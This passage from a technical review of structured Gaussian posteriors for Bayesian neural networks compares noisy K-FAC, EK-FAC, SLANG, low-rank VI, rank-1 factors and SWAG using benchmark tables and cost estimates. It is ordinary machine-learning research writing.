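Noisy K-FAC does not find the exact best MVG, partly because its split damping shrinks the posterior, as it does in Ritter and colleagues' Laplace approximation. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation or batch normalisation, the settings were $\lambda = 0.5$ and a prior variance of 0.1. With 50,000 training images, $\tau$ is 0.0001 and the damping added to each factor is 0.01 (taking $\pi = 1$). The data carry no information about a direction where $A$ has eigenvalue 1 and $G$ has eigenvalue 0, so its variance should equal the prior's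 0.1. The algorithm instead gives it a precision of $100{,}000 \times 1.01 \times 0.01 = 1{,}010$, or a variance of 0.001.

The other reason is that K-FAC estimates the two factors separately. Maximising the ELBO over MVGs, with the prior left out and the column covariance $V_c$ held fixed, gives a row covariance $U$ that satisfies

$$U^{-1} = \frac{N}{\lambda p}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(g^\top V_c\, g)\,aa^\top\big].$$

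An example with a large output gradient should therefore count for more in the input factor, but K-FAC weights all examples equally. The two weightings agree when the sizes of inputs and gradients are unrelated. *Clarifying Shampoo* (2026), a paper on a related family of optimisers, traces a coupled update of this kind to 2019 work on natural-gradient VI.

### Regression and the speed of convergence

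Zhang and colleagues tested the methods on the same ten UCI regression problems as Louizos and Welling, with networks of the same size. Their baselines included Bayes by Backprop, which fits a mean-field Gaussian with ordinary gradients.

| Data set | RMSE, noisy Adam | RMSE, noisy K-FAC | Log-likelihood, Bayes by Backprop | Log-likelihood, noisy Adam | Log-likelihood, noisy K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
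| Boston | 3.03 | 2.74 | −2.60 | −2.56 | −2.45 |
| Concrete | 5.61 | 5.02 | −3.15 | −3.15 | −3.04 |
| Energy | 0.84 | 0.49 | −1.50 | −1.63 | −1.42 |
| Kin8nm | 0.079 | 0.076 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.15 |
| Naval | 0.001 | 0.000 | 6.14 | 6.23 | 7.08 |
| Power plant | 4.00 | 3.89 | −2.81 | −2.80 | −2.78 |
| Protein | 4.38 | 4.10 | −2.88 | −2.90 | −2.84 |
| Wine | 0.644 | 0.637 | −0.98 | −0.98 | −0.97 |
| Yacht | 1.29 | 0.98 | −2.41 | −2.41 | −2.32 |
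| Year | 9.07 | 8.89 | −3.61 | −3.62 | −3.60 |

Noisy K-FAC had the best log-likelihood of the three on every data set, though its margin on Wine was smaller than the standard error. On Yacht all three were badly underconfident. With an error of 0.98, well-chosen error bars would give a log-likelihood of about −1.40, and probabilistic backpropagation reached −1.63 despite a slightly larger error. Since all three share this fault, it probably comes from their common set-up, such as the prior on the noise level, rather than from the covariance.

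Noisy K-FAC has mixed results against other matrix Gaussian methods. Zhang and colleagues state that it beat Sun and colleagues' method on all but Yacht and Year, but in their supplementary results Sun and colleagues' method also has the better log-likelihood on Energy, at −1.15 against −1.42. The 2016 model with pseudo-data was ahead of noisy K-FAC on four problems, about level on two and behind on four. The 2016 model's log-likelihood on Naval was 5.84 in this comparison, more than double the original figure, which is another sign of how sensitive these benchmarks are to the set-up.

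Noisy K-FAC differs from noisy Adam in that its posterior includes correlations and it uses a better curvature matrix to update the mean. Comparing noisy Adam with Bayes by Backprop helps separate these effects, because both fit a mean-field Gaussian and only the optimiser differs. Noisy Adam had a better log-likelihood on six problems and a worse one on four, mostly by small amounts, so changing the optimiser alone made little difference to the final predictions.

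The training curves on two of the data sets fit this reading. Noisy Adam needed fewer iterations than Bayes by Backprop but levelled off at a similar ELBO. Noisy K-FAC took roughly half as many iterations to converge and reached a clearly higher ELBO. The faster convergence is a benefit of the optimiser. The higher final ELBO probably reflects the richer posterior, but a better optimiser can also find a better region of the loss surface. A run that updated the mean with K-FAC but sampled independent noise would have settled the question, but Zhang and colleagues did not include one.

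Halving the number of iterations would reduce the total arithmetic for a convolution that needs 1.4 times as much per iteration, but not for a wide dense layer that needs nine times as much.

### CIFAR-10

The convolutional test used VGG-16, an image classifier, with half the usual number of filters. This version has 13 convolutional layers, one dense layer and about 3.7 million weights. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Augmentation means random crops and horizontal flips of the training images, and batch normalisation rescales each layer's values using mini-batch statistics.

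| Method | Neither | Augmentation | Batch normalisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 81.79 | 88.35 | 85.75 | 91.39 |
| K-FAC, no noise | 82.39 | 88.89 | 86.86 | 92.13 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 82.82 | 88.31 | Unstable | Unstable |
| Noisy Adam | 82.68 | 88.23 | Unstable | Unstable |
| Noisy K-FAC | 85.52 | 89.35 | 88.22 | 92.01 |

With batch normalisation, the two diagonal methods worked only with a very small $\lambda$, so Zhang and colleagues left those results out. As a result, only the half of the table without batch normalisation compares a structured posterior with a diagonal one.

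Noisy K-FAC's lead of 3.7 points over SGD in the first column has three parts. The optimiser accounts for 0.6 points, which is ordinary K-FAC's gain over SGD. Weight decay, which noisy K-FAC applies through its prior, accounts for about one point. When Zhang and colleagues added the same amount to ordinary K-FAC, its accuracy rose to 83.51% from the 82.52% listed in the published version of *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference*. The remaining two points come from the weight noise. The diagonal methods gained only about one point over SGD from noise and weight decay together, which suggests that correlated noise regularises better than independent noise. However, Zhang and colleagues tuned the step sizes differently for noisy Adam and reported no error bars, and with 10,000 test images, sampling error alone is about 0.4 points.

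Noisy K-FAC's advantage shrinks as other regularisation is added. With both data augmentation and batch normalisation, ordinary K-FAC was slightly more accurate. Zhang and colleagues also reduced $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.1 when they used augmentation, which made the posterior narrower than it would be under standard Bayesian inference. They suggest that augmentation in effect enlarges the training set.

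Noisy K-FAC improved calibration more than accuracy. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* reports that expected calibration error fell from 0.166 with ordinary K-FAC to 0.089 with noisy K-FAC, and from 0.118 to 0.025 when both used batch normalisation. But the calibration test did not include a diagonal posterior, so it shows the benefit of averaging over noisy weights, not whether modelling correlations between the weights helps.

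### Agreement with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The best evidence for the correlations comes from much smaller networks. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) draws samples from the posterior itself instead of fitting a Gaussian to it. It is far too slow for large networks but accurate enough on small ones to serve as a reference. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with ten hidden units on 20 examples and computed the variance of each method's predictions on 100 others. They then measured the correlation between these variances and HMC's, averaged over ten trials:

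| Data set | Probabilistic backpropagation | Noisy Adam | Noisy K-FAC | Block-tridiagonal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Concrete | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Energy | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Kin8nm | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Naval | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Power plant | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Wine | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Yacht | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

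Noisy K-FAC agreed with HMC better than both mean-field methods did on all eight data sets. The optimiser probably doesn't explain the difference, since noisy Adam had 20,000 passes over 20 examples to converge. Including correlations between adjacent layers added at most 0.03, far less than including correlations within layers. In Ober and Aitchison's results, by contrast, linking the layers gave the largest gain, though they used a deeper network and a different method.

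However, a correlation coefficient does not depend on scale. A posterior would still score 1 if every predictive variance were a tenth of its correct value. The test therefore shows that noisy K-FAC is better at identifying which predictions are uncertain, but it cannot detect the overall shrinkage that mean-field VI often causes.

Identifying uncertain predictions is useful in *active learning*, where a model chooses which examples someone should label next. Zhang and colleagues started with 20 labelled examples. Nine times, they added the new example with the highest predictive variance and retrained the network. As a control, they also added examples at random. On the Concrete data, choosing by variance rather than at random reduced noisy K-FAC's error from 12.30 to 11.67, while noisy Adam's barely changed, from 12.58 to 12.56. On all eight data sets, choosing by variance helped noisy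 K-FAC at least as much as it helped noisy Adam, though often by less than the standard error.

Even so, active learning is a poor test of a posterior. HMC did worse on Concrete with examples chosen by variance (11.48) than with random ones (10.56). Zhang and colleagues concluded that better variance estimates do not reliably lead to better active learning.

Zhang and colleagues also used the posterior to guide exploration in reinforcement learning, by rewarding an agent for reaching states that changed its model of the environment. Agents using noisy K-FAC explored more efficiently than those using Bayes by Backprop on three control tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to better uncertainty estimates, because the same algorithm trained the policy in both cases. But the environment models differed in optimiser as well as posterior, and they were learning throughout, so faster learning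 could also have helped.

### Correcting the eigenvalues

Even when the eigenvectors of K-FAC's factors are good directions, the curvature along direction $(i,j)$ has to be the product of two eigenvalues, $\alpha_i\gamma_j$. Bae, Zhang and Grosse (2018), in *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient*, keep the eigenvectors but measure the curvature along each direction separately. With $Q_A$ and $Q_G$ for the eigenvectors, the correction is

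$$R_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_A^\top\, \nabla_W \log p(y \mid x, W)\; Q_G\big)_{ij}^2\Big],$$

which the algorithm tracks with another moving average. The posterior precision along direction $(i,j)$ is then $\frac{N}{\lambda}R_{ij} + \delta$. Bae and colleagues call the method *noisy EK-FAC*, after an optimiser that other researchers had introduced the same year.

In the earlier example of a layer with one weight and two training examples, $R$ gives the correct curvature of 0 instead of K-FAC's 4, because it averages the products. In larger layers the eigenvectors may still be wrong, but given those eigenvectors, $R$ approximates the Fisher matrix with the smallest possible squared error. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) uses the same corrected factors to estimate a trained network's uncertainty without variational training.

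$R$ has one entry per weight, so it takes as much memory as a diagonal covariance. This is half as much as the factors take in the dense example layer, and about a ninth as much in the convolution. Bae and colleagues state that the method adds no computational overhead, but they give no timings. Updating the mean now requires rotating the gradient into the eigenbasis and back, which takes twice as many multiplications as in noisy K-FAC, and sampling can no longer use triangular matrices. With the intervals above, and without counting the update of $R$, these changes add about 7% to the convolution's arithmetic but nearly double the dense layer's, so the claim is reasonable only for large convolutions.

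On the UCI problems, noisy EK-FAC had a better log-likelihood than noisy K-FAC on nine of ten data sets. The gain was clear on Naval (7.29 against 7.08) and Yacht (−2.22 against −2.32) but within the standard errors on several others. Because $R$ was unstable with small mini-batches, Bae and colleagues reset it to K-FAC's eigenvalues every 50 iterations.

They then repeated the CIFAR-10 test with the same halved VGG-16:

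| Method | Neither | Augmentation | Batch normalisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy K-FAC | 85.52 | 89.35 | 88.22 | 92.01 |
| Noisy EK-FAC | 87.07 | 89.86 | 88.45 | 92.22 |
| Gain | 1.55 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.21 |

Only the gain of 1.55 points is well above sampling error, and its cause is uncertain. Noisy EK-FAC adds the prior's precision exactly in each direction, so it also removes the severe shrinkage that split damping causes at the settings used in that column. Bae and colleagues did not test the exact prior with uncorrected eigenvalues, or EK-FAC without noise, so the gain could come from the corrected variances, the exact prior or the better optimiser. They also did not report NLL or ECE on CIFAR-10, so the effect on the network's uncertainty there is unmeasured.

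## SLANG and low-rank variational posteriors

K-FAC uses the grid structure of a layer's weights, whereas Barber and Bishop's form, a few shared directions plus a diagonal, can correlate any two weights in the network. Mishkin, Nielsen and colleagues (2018), in *SLANG*, fit a posterior of this kind to neural networks with natural-gradient VI. They put the structure in the precision matrix instead of the covariance:

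$$P = HH^\top + \Psi,$$

where $H$ has one row for each of the $d$ weights and $L$ columns, and $\Psi$ is diagonal. The name stands for "stochastic, low-rank, approximate natural-gradient".

### Low-rank precision and low-rank covariance

A low-rank precision marks a few directions that the data determine well, whereas a low-rank covariance marks a few directions in which the weights vary widely. Three weights show the difference. Suppose each has a prior variance of 1, the output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$ with noise of variance 1, and all 33 training inputs are $(1,1,1)$. The data then determine the sum of the weights and nothing else:

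$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 34 & 33 & 33 \\ 33 & 34 & 33 \\ 33 & 33 & 34 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.67 & -0.33 & -0.33 \\ -0.33 & 0.67 & -0.33 \\ -0.33 & -0.33 & 0.67 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The precision is the identity plus a single column times its transpose, so SLANG with $L = 1$ can represent it exactly. A covariance with shared directions would need two of them. With only one direction $v$, the off-diagonal entries are $v_1v_2$, $v_1v_3$ and $v_2v_3$, and their product is a square, so they can't all be negative, as they must be here.

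Now suppose the data determine the differences between the weights but not their sum, so that the variance is 1 along $(1,1,1)$ and 0.01 in every direction perpendicular to it. Every off-diagonal entry of the covariance is now $+0.33$, so one column is enough to represent the covariance. The precision needs two columns because its off-diagonal entries are all $-33$.

If the prior treats all weights alike and the data determine $r$ of $d$ directions, the low-rank factor needs $r$ columns in the precision or $d - r$ in the covariance. A large network usually has more weights than its data can determine, which favours putting the factor in the precision. But $r$ can still be in the hundreds of thousands, and Mishkin and colleagues used at most 32 columns.

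### One SLANG update

Each step starts by drawing weights from the current posterior and computing the gradient $g_i$ of the log-likelihood for each of the $B$ examples in a mini-batch. Ordinary backpropagation returns only the sum of these gradients. SLANG instead keeps each layer's inputs and output gradients and multiplies them out separately for every example. If $\beta$ is the step size, $N$ the number of training examples and $\delta$ the prior precision, the unrestricted update would be

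$$P_{\text{new}} = \underbrace{(1-\beta)HH^\top + \beta\frac{N}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i g_i^\top}_{\text{rank up to } L+B} + \underbrace{(1-\beta)\Psi + \beta\delta I}_{\text{diagonal}}.$$

These gradients use the training labels, so the sum is an empirical Fisher matrix.

The first part has rank greater than $L$, so a randomised eigendecomposition reduces it to rank $L$. The algorithm multiplies the matrix by $L + 2$ random vectors, orthogonalises the results, and repeats both steps a few times, which turns the vectors towards the leading eigenvectors. It never forms the $d \times d$ matrix, because multiplying a vector by $g_ig_i^\top$ takes only a dot product and a rescaling of $g_i$. The new $H$ holds the top $L$ eigenvectors, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue.

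Simply discarding the other directions would lower the precision and make the posterior too wide. SLANG therefore adds the diagonal of the discarded part to $\Psi$. Suppose that part is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & -3 \\ -3 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

for two of the weights, meaning that the data determine their difference. The correction keeps the two 3s and loses the two −3s. The extra precision along the difference falls from 6 to 3, and the sum, about which this part held no information, gains 3. Mishkin and colleagues prove that the diagonal of the precision stays exactly what the unrestricted update would have made it, given the same gradients. This preserves each weight's variance when the other weights are known, but not its marginal variance, which also depends on the lost correlations. With $L = 0$, only the correction remains and SLANG becomes the diagonal method VOGN.

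The step for the mean multiplies the gradient of the regularised loss by $P^{-1}$. The Woodbury identity makes this feasible:

$$(\Psi + HH^\top)^{-1} = \Psi^{-1} - \Psi^{-1}H\,(I + H^\top\Psi^{-1}H)^{-1}H^\top\Psi^{-1}.$$

The only matrix left to invert, apart from diagonal ones, is $L \times L$. Sampling uses a similar trick. With $V = \Psi^{-1/2}H$ and standard Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$, a sample is

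$$w = \mu + \Psi^{-1/2}(I + VV^\top)^{-1/2}\varepsilon.$$

For $L = 1$, the root reduces the noise along $v$ by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + \|v\|^2}$ and leaves the noise orthogonal to $v$ unchanged. For larger $L$, computing the root again requires only an $L \times L$ matrix computed from $V^\top V$.

### Time and memory

With $S$ weight samples per step, SLANG takes time of order $dL^2 + dLBS$ and memory of order $dL + dBS$. Both grow linearly with the number of weights. The table gives estimates for the two example layers, with a mini-batch of 128, one sample per step and a convolution applied at 14 by 14 locations.

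| | Dense, 1,024 × 1,024 | Convolution, 3 × 3, 512 to 512 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, L = 1 | 8.4 MB | 19 MB |
| Precision, L = 10 | 46 MB | 104 MB |
| Precision, L = 32 | 138 MB | 311 MB |
| Gradients for 128 examples | 537 MB | 1.2 GB |
| Multiplying by the random vectors once, L = 10 | 3.5 billion multiplications | 7.8 billion |
| Ordinary forward and backward pass | 0.4 billion | 178 billion |

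At $L = 10$, the convolution's precision needs about as much memory as its two K-FAC factors (86 MB), but the per-example gradients need over ten times as much. For a network of 25 million weights, these gradients would take about 13 GB. A dense layer can avoid storing them because each is the outer product of an input vector and an output-gradient vector. Five rounds of multiplying by the random vectors would add less than a quarter to the convolution's arithmetic, but for the dense layer they would take over forty times as much arithmetic as its ordinary pass.

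### Experiments on small models

Mishkin and colleagues first tested SLANG on logistic regression, where the models were small enough to compute the best full-covariance Gaussian. The table compares that Gaussian with the best mean-field Gaussian and with SLANG. KL is the symmetric divergence from the full-covariance solution.

| Data set (features) | KL, mean-field | KL, L = 1 | KL, L = 10 | NLL, mean-field | NLL, L = 10 | NLL, full covariance |
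|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian (14) | 1,946 | 332 | 17 | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| Breast Cancer (10) | 7.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.094 | 0.092 | 0.091 |
| a1a (123) | 129 | 31 | 12 | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| USPS, 3 against 5 (256) | 71 | 15 | 4.5 | 0.138 | 0.131 | 0.130 |

A single column removed most of the divergence on all four data sets. But even the full covariance improved the test NLL by at most 0.008, so a much better posterior approximation made little difference to predictions on ordinary test data. On Breast Cancer, a full-covariance method that uses the same empirical Fisher matrix as SLANG has the same divergence, so SLANG's remaining error comes from that matrix and not from the low rank.

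On the a1a dataset, SLANG with a ten-column low-rank factor did not recover the pattern of covariances. Mishkin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the problem, which they give as 1,605 dimensions, but 1,605 is the number of training examples.

The UCI regression networks had one hidden layer of 50 units and fewer than a thousand weights. With $L = 1$, SLANG had a better log-likelihood than Bayes by Backprop on five of eight data sets, tied on one and did worse on two. Dropout beat SLANG on five. Tuning mattered as much as the covariance. On Naval, SLANG scored 4.76, while Bayes by Backprop scored 4.61 in this comparison and 5.34 in another experiment in the same paper.

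The largest network classified MNIST digits. It had two hidden layers of 400 units, or about 478,000 weights.

| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop (mean-field) | 1.82% |
| SLANG, L = 1 | 2.00% |
| SLANG, L = 2 | 1.95% |
| SLANG, L = 4 | 1.81% |
| SLANG, L = 8 | 1.92% |
| SLANG, L = 16 | 1.77% |
| SLANG, L = 32 | 1.73% |

The error mostly falls as the rank rises, but the best model misclassifies only nine fewer test images than the mean-field baseline. That baseline came from an earlier publication, which may have used a different set-up.

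SLANG's advantage in training speed was clearer. In logistic regression it converged faster than a mean-field natural-gradient method, and at higher ranks it matched a full-covariance one. In networks with 50 hidden units it also converged much faster than Bayes by Backprop, but that method uses ordinary gradients, so the optimiser may explain part of the difference. SLANG's ELBO did not always settle at a local optimum, and Mishkin and colleagues could not determine why. They tested only feed-forward networks because the software of the time did not provide per-example gradients for other architectures.

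### Low-rank covariances trained by ordinary gradients

Researchers had trained low-rank plus diagonal covariances by gradient ascent on the ELBO since at least 2017, as *Batch, match, and patch* (2024) recounts, but only for shallow models. Tomczak, Swaroop and Turner (2020), in *Efficient Low Rank Gaussian Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, extended this to convolutional networks. Each layer has its own covariance,

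$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} v_kv_k^\top + \mathrm{diag}(\sigma^2).$$

Their main improvement was to sample a layer's outputs instead of its weights. Each direction $v_k$ has the shape of a weight matrix, so one can pass the input through the mean weights and each $v_k$, multiply each $v_k$ output by a random number, and add the results to the mean output. Every example in the batch then gets its own noise without its own copy of the weights, which makes the gradients less noisy. On MNIST with $L = 2$, separate noise gave an NLL of 0.057, compared with 0.112 when the whole batch shared one sample. The shared directions also work for convolutions, where output sampling fails for a diagonal covariance. However, a layer with four directions needs six forward passes instead of one: one for the mean, four for the directions and one for the independent variances. This adds far more computation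 to a convolution than SLANG does.

When Tomczak and colleagues learned $\sigma^2$ along with the directions, correlations helped only a toy network with ten hidden units. With two layers of 100 units on MNIST, adding ten directions to a learned diagonal did not change the final NLL. They then fixed $\sigma^2$ at a small constant, and the directions reduced the NLL from 0.076 to 0.057. One reviewer noted in the published NeurIPS 2020 reviews that this posterior is in some ways more restricted than a mean-field one, because it has almost no noise outside a few directions.

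Harvey, Pleiss and Hughes (2026) offer a possible explanation in *Occam's Razor is Only as Sharp as Your ELBO*. They study Bayesian linear regression in which the ELBO also sets the strength of the signal and the noise. They prove that a diagonal covariance gives predictions on the training inputs too much variance, so the model attributes too much of the data to noise and underfits. The same excess appears in the first section's two-weight example, where the variance on familiar inputs was 0.38 instead of 0.2. A low-rank covariance with a tiny fixed diagonal has too little variance and overfits. By this account, Tomczak and colleagues' learned diagonal started with too much noise, which ten directions among 10,000 weights could not correct. Their constant diagonal started with too little noise and improved as they added directions.

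Harvey and colleagues also prove underfitting for a low-rank plus learned diagonal covariance, but only when $L$ of the weights have no independent noise. Their proof therefore doesn't cover the second three-weight covariance above, which has one shared direction and needs independent noise on all three weights. They add that nobody seems to have used the low-rank form with a tiny fixed diagonal, though Tomczak and colleagues' version is very close to it.

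With the constant diagonal, Tomczak and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on four image data sets. The table gives two of them.

| Method | CIFAR-10: NLL | Accuracy | ECE | CIFAR-100: NLL | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights only | 0.523 | 87.7% | 0.080 | 2.111 | 59.2% | 0.218 |
| Dropout | 0.534 | 87.5% | 0.084 | 2.121 | 59.3% | 0.227 |
| Mean-field VI | 0.697 | 76.6% | 0.071 | 2.239 | 41.1% | 0.100 |
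| Low rank, L = 1 | 0.413 | 87.0% | 0.044 | 1.819 | 57.8% | 0.154 |
| Low rank, L = 4 | 0.382 | 87.2% | 0.018 | 1.634 | 58.1% | 0.096 |

A few directions of correlated noise improved NLL and calibration considerably over the trained weights alone, but slightly reduced accuracy. The large gap to mean-field VI is weaker evidence that correlations help. In published CIFAR-10 results, VOGN, which also has a diagonal covariance, reached 84.3% accuracy and an NLL of 0.477 on the same architecture, so much of the mean-field network's deficit probably came from how it was trained.

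The gains were also less consistent on other networks. With AlexNet on house-number photographs, the trained weights alone had the best NLL (0.293, against 0.312 for the best low-rank posterior). With LeNet, a small convolutional network, mean-field VI did slightly better on CIFAR-10.

### Rank-1 factors on ImageNet

In *Efficient and Scalable Bayesian Neural Nets with Rank-1 Factors*, Dusenberry, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) scaled to ImageNet by making far fewer parameters random. They train a single value for each weight $w_{ij}$ and multiply it by $r_is_j$, where $r_i$ is a random factor for the input unit and $s_j$ is one for the output unit. If $r_i$ is 1.1, all the weights leaving unit $i$ grow by 10%. The MVG with diagonal factors has a similar formula, but its $u_i$ and $v_j$ are fixed variances and each weight has its own noise.

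The example dense layer has only 2,048 random factors for its million weights. With so few, it is practical to use a mixture of several Gaussians, each around a different solution. Dusenberry and colleagues used four. They included mean-field VI only in their CIFAR experiments, which used a wide residual network with 36.5 million weights. BatchEnsemble is the same kind of mixture without noise around each solution.

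| Method | ImageNet, ResNet-50: NLL | Accuracy | ECE | CIFAR-100: NLL | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights only | 0.943 | 76.1% | 0.039 | 0.875 | 79.8% | 0.085 |
| Mean-field VI | – | – | – | 1.030 | 77.3% | 0.111 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.951 | 76.5% | 0.053 | 0.734 | 81.5% | 0.033 |
| Rank-1, Gaussian | 0.886 | 77.3% | 0.017 | 0.692 | 81.3% | 0.018 |
| Ensemble of separate networks | 0.877 | 77.5% | 0.031 | 0.666 | 82.7% | 0.021 |

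On ImageNet, the rank-1 network had 26.0 million parameters, against 25.6 million for the ordinary network and 146.7 million for the ensemble. The rank-1 network saves memory but not computing time, since every training example passes through all four components. Comparing it with BatchEnsemble suggests that the noise itself is useful. The comparison with mean-field VI doesn't isolate the effect of correlations, because the rank-1 network also has a mixture and no noise on individual weights. Dusenberry and colleagues suspect that mean-field VI underfitted because of noisy gradients and a prior that regularised every weight too strongly.

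### Low-rank precisions in online learning

*Low-rank extended Kalman filtering for online learning of neural networks* (Chang, Durán-Martín and colleagues, 2023) uses the same form of posterior as SLANG for online learning, where a network updates its posterior after each new observation. The method approximates the network as linear around its current weights, so each observation adds one column per network output to the precision. The algorithm keeps the $L$ most important columns and moves the diagonal of the rest into $\Psi$, as SLANG does. It needs no random samples or step size, and processing one example at a time avoids storing a batch of gradients. With $C$ outputs, an update takes time of order $d(L + C)^2$. Chang and colleagues report that it learned faster than diagonal versions and gave better predictions than online Laplace approximations on several tasks.

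*Bayesian Online Natural Gradient (BONG)* (Jones, Chang and Murphy, 2024) puts this algorithm and online versions of SLANG into one framework. The BONG update drops the KL term and takes a single natural-gradient step from the previous posterior, which gives exact Bayesian inference in simple conjugate models. *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026) uses the same update, with diagonal, low-rank plus diagonal and full covariances, to adapt a trained model to changing data after deployment.

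## SWAG and its results on large convolutional networks

SLANG and the other low-rank posteriors learn their shared directions by optimising an objective, which adds computation to every training step. *SWAG* instead estimates them from the weights visited during ordinary training. In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) kept running stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a trained network, recorded the weights along the way, and fitted a Gaussian to them. On ImageNet networks with tens of millions of weights, they tested a low-rank plus diagonal covariance and a purely diagonal one, *SWAG-Diag*, around the same mean. Few other experiments compare structured and diagonal covariances so directly at that size.

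### The algorithm

SWAG extends *stochastic weight averaging* (SWA), which runs SGD at a constant, fairly high learning rate and averages the weights it visits. The inventors of SWA argue that ordinary training stops near the edge of a region of good solutions, and that the average lies closer to its centre. SWA produces a single network. SWAG adds a covariance around it:

1. **Continue training.** Start from trained weights and run SGD at a constant learning rate.
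2. **Update two averages.** At regular intervals, take a snapshot $w_i$ of the weights and update the running averages $\bar w$ of the weights and $\overline{w^2}$ of their squares.
3. **Store the deviation.** Add $w_i - \bar w$ as a new column of a matrix $D$. Once $D$ has $K = 20$ columns, drop the oldest each time.
4. **Form the covariance.** At the end of training, compute

$$\Sigma_{\text{diag}} = \mathrm{diag}\big(\overline{w^2} - \bar w^2\big), \qquad \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}} = \frac{1}{K-1}DD^\top, \qquad \Sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Sigma_{\text{diag}} + \Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}\big).$$

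5. **Sample.** Draw standard Gaussian noise $z_1$, with one entry per weight, and $z_2$, with $K$ entries, and set

$$w = \bar w + \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,\Sigma_{\text{diag}}^{1/2} z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,D z_2.$$

6. **Predict.** Recompute the batch-normalisation statistics for each sampled network, then average the predictions of 30 such networks.

SWAG-Diag skips step 3 and samples from a Gaussian with mean $\bar w$ and covariance $\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$.

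Batch normalisation adds a lot of computation to the last step. A trained network stores the mean and variance of each channel's values, and these are no longer accurate once the weights change. On a wide residual network, Maddox and colleagues found that recomputing these statistics for every sample improved the NLL significantly.

The covariance has a factor of one half because both terms contain the variance of each weight, so their plain sum would count it twice. But only the low-rank term contains covariances, so halving it also halves the correlations. If the snapshots exactly reproduce the covariance of the two weights from the first section, which have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, SWAG gives each weight its correct variance but a correlation of 0.45. The variance of their sum is then 2.9 instead of 3.8, and the variance of their difference is 1.1 instead of 0.2. SWAG-Diag gives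 2 for both, so SWAG corrects half of SWAG-Diag's error.

SWAG-Diag keeps the full variance of every weight, unlike mean-field VI and diagonal Laplace approximations, so results for SWAG-Diag may not apply to them.

### Storage and time for ResNet-152

ResNet-152, the largest network in the experiments, has 60.2 million weights, so one copy of them takes 241 megabytes. SWAG-Diag stores two vectors of that size, $\bar w$ and $\overline{w^2}$. SWAG stores these and 20 deviation vectors.

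| | SWAG-Diag | SWAG, K = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored vectors | 2 | 22 |
| Storage | 0.48 GB | 5.3 GB |
| Multiplications to sample the weights | 60 million | 1.3 billion |
| Training images for batch normalisation, per sample | 128,000 | 128,000 |

The vectors can stay in main memory, since the GPU needs them only when it takes a snapshot or draws a sample. SWAG uses more storage than K-FAC. For the example convolution, its covariance takes 198 megabytes, while K-FAC's two Kronecker factors take 86.

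Training time is nearly the same for both versions. On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues started from publicly available trained networks and ran ten more epochs of 1.28 million images each, taking four snapshots per epoch. The extra arithmetic is negligible because the averages are updated only 40 times.

Prediction is slow with both SWAG and its diagonal version, and the correlations add little to the computation. Sampling the weights of ResNet-152 with 20 directions takes about a tenth of the arithmetic of classifying one image. Both versions then have to pass 10% of the training set through each sampled network to recompute the batch-normalisation statistics. For 30 samples, this takes three forward passes over the whole training set, roughly the arithmetic of one training epoch. Reusing the same 30 samples avoids repeating this step, but every later prediction still requires 30 forward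 passes.

Fewer samples may be enough. With a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, about three samples matched the NLL of the averaged network, but accuracy stabilized only at about 30.

### ImageNet

The table compares both versions with ordinary training (SGD), the averaged network alone (SWA), and the averaged network after temperature scaling on validation data. SWA is the fairest baseline because its weights are the mean of both posteriors.

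| Method | DenseNet-161: accuracy | NLL | ECE | ResNet-152: accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 77.79% | 0.9094 | 0.0545 | 78.39% | 0.8716 | 0.0478 |
| SWA | 78.60% | 0.8655 | 0.0509 | 78.92% | 0.8682 | 0.0605 |
| SWAG-Diag | 78.59% | 0.8559 | 0.0459 | 78.96% | 0.8584 | 0.0566 |
| SWAG | 78.59% | 0.8303 | 0.0204 | 79.08% | 0.8205 | 0.0279 |
| SWA, temperature scaling | 78.60% | 0.8359 | 0.0190 | 78.92% | 0.8226 | 0.0183 |

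Modelling correlations between weights improved SWAG's predicted probabilities but barely changed its accuracy. Adding independent noise to the averaged network's weights lowered the negative log-likelihood by about 0.01. Adding the low-rank part of the covariance, which captures the correlations, lowered it by a further 0.026 on DenseNet-161 and 0.038 on ResNet-152, roughly three-quarters of SWAG's total gain. The low-rank part also halved the calibration error.

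Temperature scaling achieved most of this without any posterior. It closed 84% of the NLL gap between SWA and SWAG on DenseNet-161 and 96% on ResNet-152, and it was better calibrated than SWAG on both. On ordinary ImageNet test images, SWAG therefore mostly contributes a general reduction in confidence. Maddox and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling to SWAG-Diag, so a single temperature parameter might have closed most of its gap to SWAG too.

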